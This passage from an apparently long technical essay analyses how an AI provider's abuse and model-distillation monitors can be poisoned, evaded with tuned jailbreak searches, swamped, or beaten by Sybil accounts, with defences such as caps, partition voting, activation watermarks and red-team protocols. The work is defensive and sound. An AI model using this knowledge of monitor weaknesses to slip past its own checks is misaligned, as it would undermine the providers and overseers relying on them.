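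Vetted customers are also probably larger, older businesses, so a detector that works well on their traffic may wrongly flag students. The service could vet a random sample of ordinary accounts instead, but the people who agree to a check may differ from those who refuse. The experimental evidence is also thin, since Kloft and Laskov's 500 trusted requests came from a single website.

### Capping each account's influence

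An influence cap limits how many of an account's requests count towards the detector's baseline for normal traffic. The detector still scores every request, including those over the cap.

A cap's effect depends on how unevenly honest customers use the service. Suppose 900,000 honest accounts send one request a day and the other 100,000 send 91 each, so the average is still 10. Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba operation give two examples of hostile traffic. At its peak, the operation sent 3 million requests in a day from 3,500 accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports an earlier count of 28 million responses to almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 620,000 requests a day and 25 per account. The table shows the contamination fraction that each would produce at the example service.

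| Requests counted per account per day | 3,500 accounts, 3 million requests | 25,000 accounts, 620,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 5.8% |
| At most 20 | 2.4% | 15% |
| One | 0.35% | 2.4% |

A cap of 20 works well against the 3,500 busy accounts but makes the case with 25,000 accounts worse, because it removes only a fifth of those accounts' requests but 71% of the honest requests, most of which come from heavy customers. A cap of one avoids this problem because the contamination fraction then equals the attacker's share of accounts.

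By Kloft and Laskov's formula, the 3,500 accounts could move the centre of the baseline by up to 0.3 radii without a cap, and by up to 0.0035 radii with a cap of one. But with a cap of one, the detector would score the ordinary behaviour of heavy honest customers as more unusual, because they send 91% of honest requests and would supply only 10% of the honest part of the baseline. A separate baseline for heavy customers would help them, although an attacker could fill a smaller baseline more easily.

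The case for a cap rests on a calculation that is reliable for a given number of hostile accounts, but a cap does not limit that number.

### Delayed updates and rollback

If the service waits two weeks before adding new traffic to the baseline, it has time to ban some of the hostile accounts and can keep their requests out of the baseline. For example, if it bans 10% of a campaign's remaining accounts each day, by the end of the delay it will have banned 77% of the accounts that were active on the first day.

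The delay makes the baseline slightly out of date. In the earlier example of customers whose request volumes grow by 5% a month, a two-week delay raises the false positive rate from 0.13% to 0.19%, adding about 600 false alarms per million accounts. A sudden change, such as the launch of a popular new model, would cause many more.

Two weeks may also be too short. OpenAI needed almost four weeks to disrupt the extraction campaign it reported, so a monitor with a two-week delay would already have learned from the campaign's early traffic. The service therefore needs to be able to restore an older baseline and rebuild it without traffic from the accounts it has since banned.

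To roll back the influence of hostile accounts, the service has to keep a record of what each account contributed. A weekly profile of 1,024 numbers for each of a million accounts takes about 4 gigabytes, so a year of profiles takes about 210 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage, because a year of profiles reveals a good deal about what each customer does. A rollback also removes only the contributions of accounts that the service has identified as hostile.

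### A vote among 101 detectors

Caps and delays reduce the attacker's influence but guarantee nothing about a particular alarm. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method with a guarantee, which assigns each training record to one of k groups using a fixed calculation on the record itself. A separate classifier is trained on each group, and the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

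The service can apply this to accounts. It assigns each account to one of 101 groups, together with all of that account's traffic, and trains a detector on each group. Suppose 80 of the detectors flag a record and 21 don't. The result is safe against

⌊(80 − 21) / 2⌋ = 29 corrupted groups

In the worst case, the detectors of all 29 corrupted groups had flagged the record. The vote then becomes 51 to 50 and the record is still flagged, but a thirtieth corrupted group could reverse the result. The guarantee also protects honest customers, since an attacker who corrupts 29 groups can't get a record flagged if only 21 detectors flagged it before.

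The protection is weaker when the vote is close. A record that 55 detectors flag is safe against only four corrupted groups, and a unanimous vote is safe against no more than 50. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves each detector less data to learn from. On a set of German traffic signs, Levine and Feizi's vote among 50 classifiers was right 89% of the time, and at least half the test images were provably safe against 20 added or deleted training images. With 100 classifiers, accuracy fell to 56%, and at least half the test images were provably safe against only four such changes. Splitting the data did much less harm on handwritten digits. Classifiers trained on about 20 digits each were right only half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together were right 93% of the time.

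*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no method can do much better than partition aggregation. Under the conjecture, the amount of poisoned data that any defence can tolerate depends on how many clean examples the best possible learner needs. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with that learner comes within a constant factor of the limit.

At the example service, each group would have about 9,900 honest accounts. With 1,024 features, each group's estimated centre would be about 0.32 standard deviations from the true one by chance alone, compared with 0.03 for the whole service. The groups would also be slightly too small for the uncorrected spectral filter, which starts deleting honest records when there are fewer than about 11,000 accounts. Running 101 simple detectors costs little, but running 101 language models on every request would be very expensive.

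The theorem is proven, but it covers only changes to the training data. It doesn't rule out an attacker evading all 101 detectors with an ordinary-looking request, without corrupting any of them.

### How cheap accounts defeat the vote

The theorem allows for the worst case, in which a single hostile account ruins its group's detector. If accounts are assigned to groups at random, an attacker needs about 36 accounts to reach 30 groups, which would cost $180 at five dollars each. With 500 accounts, the attacker would reach nearly every group, and the guarantee would be worthless.

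One account among 9,900 should do little damage to a detector with a cap and robust estimates, so a real attack would be harder. An attacker who could choose its groups would need about 127,000 accounts to supply 30% of the accounts in 30 groups. If the service assigns groups with a secret key, the attacker's accounts spread over all 101 groups, and the attacker needs about 429,000 accounts to reach 30% in each. It would need the same number against a single baseline for the whole service, so the vote by itself adds nothing against an attacker of this size.

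Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analysed the underlying problem for computer networks with no central authority. In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. If a system can tolerate a share φ of false identities and each attacker can hold g identities, the system can tolerate only a share φ/g of attackers. For example, if the example service could tolerate 10,000 hostile accounts, the proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found would by itself be more than twice the limit.

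Douceur proved that several natural defences fail:

- A network might make each newcomer prove that it has some resource, such as computing power. An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, an attacker can reuse the same computing power for one identity after another, without limit.
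- If existing members can vouch for new ones, and three vouchers are enough, three colluding members can admit any number of false ones.

These results apply to sign-up rules at an AI service. A puzzle that a new customer's computer has to solve once would slow an attacker down, but the attacker could keep solving puzzles and accumulating accounts. A refundable deposit would work better because the attacker couldn't reuse the money while the account is open. At $50 per account, an attacker would need $1 million to hold 20,000 accounts. Douceur makes a similar point about storage space, which a network can keep testing for as long as the identity exists. A $50 deposit would also keep out some students and hobbyists.

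### Identity checks and who should have to pass them

An AI provider is a central authority, so it can check who its customers are, which Douceur's networks could not do. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by a trusted authority is the most common solution in the research literature and the only one with the potential to eliminate the attack. But the authority must ensure that each person or company gets exactly one identity, and according to the survey, Douceur gave no method for doing so.

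The public evidence from AI services is discouraging. Anthropic announced tighter sign-up checks in February 2026, yet it counted almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba in a period that began two months later. The checks left room for a very large network, though they may still have helped. Some of the accounts may have been older or have come through routes the checks didn't cover, and without the checks there might have been more.

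Identity checks also harm honest people. A provider that collects passports has to protect them from thieves. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to hide their use of AI from a government or an employer. If a check wrongly rejected 2% of honest applicants, the example service would turn away 20,000 of its million customers.

The service could limit this harm by letting unverified accounts use the models but leaving their traffic out of the baseline. An attacker would then have to pass an identity check to poison the detector. Because the baseline would represent only verified customers, the service would have to watch for a higher false positive rate among unverified ones. This arrangement would not prevent evasion or stop an attacker who takes over a verified account with a stolen key.

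### A detector with a secret key

An attacker can practise against a detector if it can get a copy. Many misuse classifiers are publicly available, so an attacker can try thousands of prompts at home and send the service only one that works. The provider never sees the failed attempts. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by making the detector depend on a secret key. Their method works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes each word:

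1. The key generates a random direction in the space of activations.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless responses. The training turns the activations towards the secret direction when a response breaks a rule, and away from it otherwise. A penalty keeps the model's choice of words close to what it was before.
3. For each new response, the monitor measures how closely the activations line up with the secret direction. It gives more weight to later words, because harm usually becomes more explicit as a response goes on.
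4. The monitor raises an alarm if the weighted average exceeds a threshold, which the provider has set beforehand on harmless responses.

An attacker who knows the method can build a similar detector but has to guess the key. With 1,024 activations, two random directions typically overlap by about 3%, so knowing how to avoid one is little help in avoiding another.

Aremu and colleagues tested this with an automated search for jailbreak prompts. In the ordinary version, a prompt only had to produce a harmful response. In the tuned version, it also had to get past a substitute detector that the attacker controlled. For the watermark, this substitute had a different key. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe also reads activations and was trained on the same data, but it has no key.

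| Monitor | Ordinary search | Tuned search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the watermark missed less than half as many responses as the next best monitor. But the tuned search worked less well against the watermark than the ordinary search did, so a sensible attacker would use the ordinary one. If each monitor faces the search that works better against it, the watermark misses 68% of responses and the others miss 88–93%. The improvement is real but smaller than 37% suggests. The comparison is rough because the two searches produced different sets of prompts.

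An attacker could also look for prompts that work against several keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four detectors with different keys, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth. Six in 16 is about the same rate as for prompts tuned against one key, but the sample is too small to rule out that the extra keys helped the attacker.

If the key leaks, an attacker can test prompts against the real detector and keep the ones that get past it. The provider would have to choose a new key and fine-tune the model again. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters, and would take far more computing power for a leading commercial model. A provider might not notice a leak, so replacing keys on a schedule would be safer.

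The attacker in this study never learned whether the detector had flagged a prompt. At a live service, bans would reveal some of this. The service could make bans less informative by waiting a random number of days before acting on some alarms, but this would let abuse continue in the meantime.

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and customers would get this weaker model on every request. A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for the example service, because it would produce 100,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. In a separate test, the researchers taught the model secrets about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate direction. The monitor caught 80% of attempts to extract these secrets at a false positive rate of 0.01%. That rate is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to about one false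 alarm among the 11,900 comparison prompts.

The watermark would do little against model copying, because most answers copiers collect are harmless. The example service would use it for dangerous requests and rely on its other defences against copying.

### Sharing indicators between providers

Copiers that divide their work among several providers leave less evidence with each one. In the dilution example, a group with 660 requests reaches a score of 4.3 standard deviations, enough to single it out. If it divides those requests equally among four providers, its score with each is about 2.1. The providers could recover the original score by pooling their counts.

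Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information on copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed this, while the others declined to comment. Anthropic has separately said it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In these statements, the companies don't say how many campaigns the sharing has exposed, so it is hard to judge how much it helps.

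Competition law limits the cooperation. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*, the companies are unsure how much they may share under current antitrust guidelines and want the US government to clarify them. The Trump administration has proposed a centre for sharing such information.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's network address and three others block it automatically, the students lose access to all four. An attacker could cause this on purpose by sending obvious abuse through an address that many honest people use. The example service should therefore count a shared indicator as evidence in an account's score. It should also record where each indicator came from, because two providers that flag an account based on the same tip provide only one piece of evidence.

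### Responses short of a ban

After a single alarm at the example service, the odds are about 111 to 1 that the account is innocent. Acting on that alarm makes sense only if the action does at least 111 times as much good against an abuser as harm to an honest customer. A short delay before the next reply might meet this standard, but a ban almost certainly wouldn't. If a second, independent check also flags the account, the odds of innocence fall to slightly better than even, and the service could reasonably ask for proof of identity. It can reserve bans for accounts it has linked to a confirmed campaign.

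Copying a model is especially hard to judge from individual requests. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, also called *Adversarial Distillation*, lists methods for doing this, such as asking the model to criticise a chain of reasoning or to explain how it graded an answer, and notes that each also has benign uses.

The US agencies' advisory also suggests responses that a suspect may not notice. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can limit the depth of reasoning in their replies or quietly route suspected copiers to less capable models. These responses give an attacker less information than a ban. But they have the same drawback for honest customers as altered replies, and the example service would apply them to 9,999 honest customers if it acted on every first alarm. Secret measures are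 easier to defend once the service has confirmed the abuse.

The arithmetic for matching the response to the evidence is sound, but its inputs for harms and benefits are guesses. A provider could improve those guesses by recording how many customers pass an identity check, give up on it or complain.

### Planted campaigns

To measure recall, a provider can run its own campaigns and count how many the monitor catches. A small team would open accounts, send harmless requests that imitate copying or a project split into parts, and keep the details from the reviewers. The fictional people in the watermarking study served a similar purpose, because the researchers knew exactly which responses revealed a secret.

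Estimating recall precisely requires many test campaigns. If the monitor catches 40 of 50, its estimated recall is 80% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Halving that error takes 200 campaigns. The tests also take up reviewers' time, since fifty campaigns with 100 accounts each could set off 5,000 alarms, as many as the decoy flood described earlier. Running one campaign a day would add at most 100 alarms, which fits within the reviewers' spare capacity of 411. The service also has to keep the planted traffic out of its baseline to avoid poisoning the detector.

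Planted campaigns test how well the monitor catches attacks its designers thought of, so the result is probably too optimistic. Reports from other providers offer an independent check. Suppose a competitor reports 40 abusive networks that also used the example service, and the monitor had already flagged 24 of them. That suggests a recall of 60% for the kind of network the competitor can find. The service should make this comparison before adding the competitor's indicators to its own monitor.

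### A test protocol

A single recall figure says little about a monitor's robustness, because it depends on how many accounts the attacker has and how much traffic they send. The service should test the two separately:

1. Record several months of traffic and remove known abuse. Keep the honest customers who are easiest to mistake for attackers, such as security companies, translation agencies and large university courses.
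2. Set every threshold on one part of this traffic, then run the tests on another part without changing the thresholds.
3. Add simulated campaigns with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 accounts. For each number of accounts, make the hostile traffic 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the total.
4. Run each combination with attackers who evade the detector, poison its baseline over at least twelve weeks, or flood it with false alarms. Tell the testers everything about the monitor except its secret keys, and let them adapt after each attempt.
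5. Report the share of campaigns and of hostile accounts that the monitor caught, and how many abusive requests got through first. Give false positive rates for ordinary customers and for each of the difficult groups.
6. Stop the attack and measure how long the monitor takes to return to its earlier error rates.

The table illustrates part of such a report for a simple monitor that scores each account separately on a week of requests. It uses the dilution example, in which a tenth of each hostile account's requests are abusive, and a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.009%. Recall is the share of hostile accounts flagged, calculated by assuming that the counts are normally distributed and the baseline is fixed. The last column assumes that the threshold is based on the median and MAD, and that the attacker uses the same number of accounts for swamping, all with scores exactly at the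 median.

| Hostile accounts | Cost at $5 each | Recall, 0.1% of traffic | Recall, 1% of traffic | Recall, 10% of traffic | Honest accounts flagged under swamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | 71% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 90 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | Under 3% | 72% | Nearly 100% | 91 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | Under 1% | Under 3% | 78% | 107 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 3% | 450 |

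An attacker's accounts are harder to catch when the traffic is split over more of them. Testers who varied only the attacker's share of traffic could therefore measure a recall of nearly 100% or under 3% at a 10% share, depending on how many accounts they happened to use.

A monitor with low recall for accounts can still expose a campaign. For a campaign with 1,000 accounts and 0.1% of the traffic, the monitor would flag perhaps 20 accounts, and shared payment details might lead investigators to the rest. The service should repeat the whole test with account linking switched off, to show how much of its recall depends on attackers sharing payment details between accounts.
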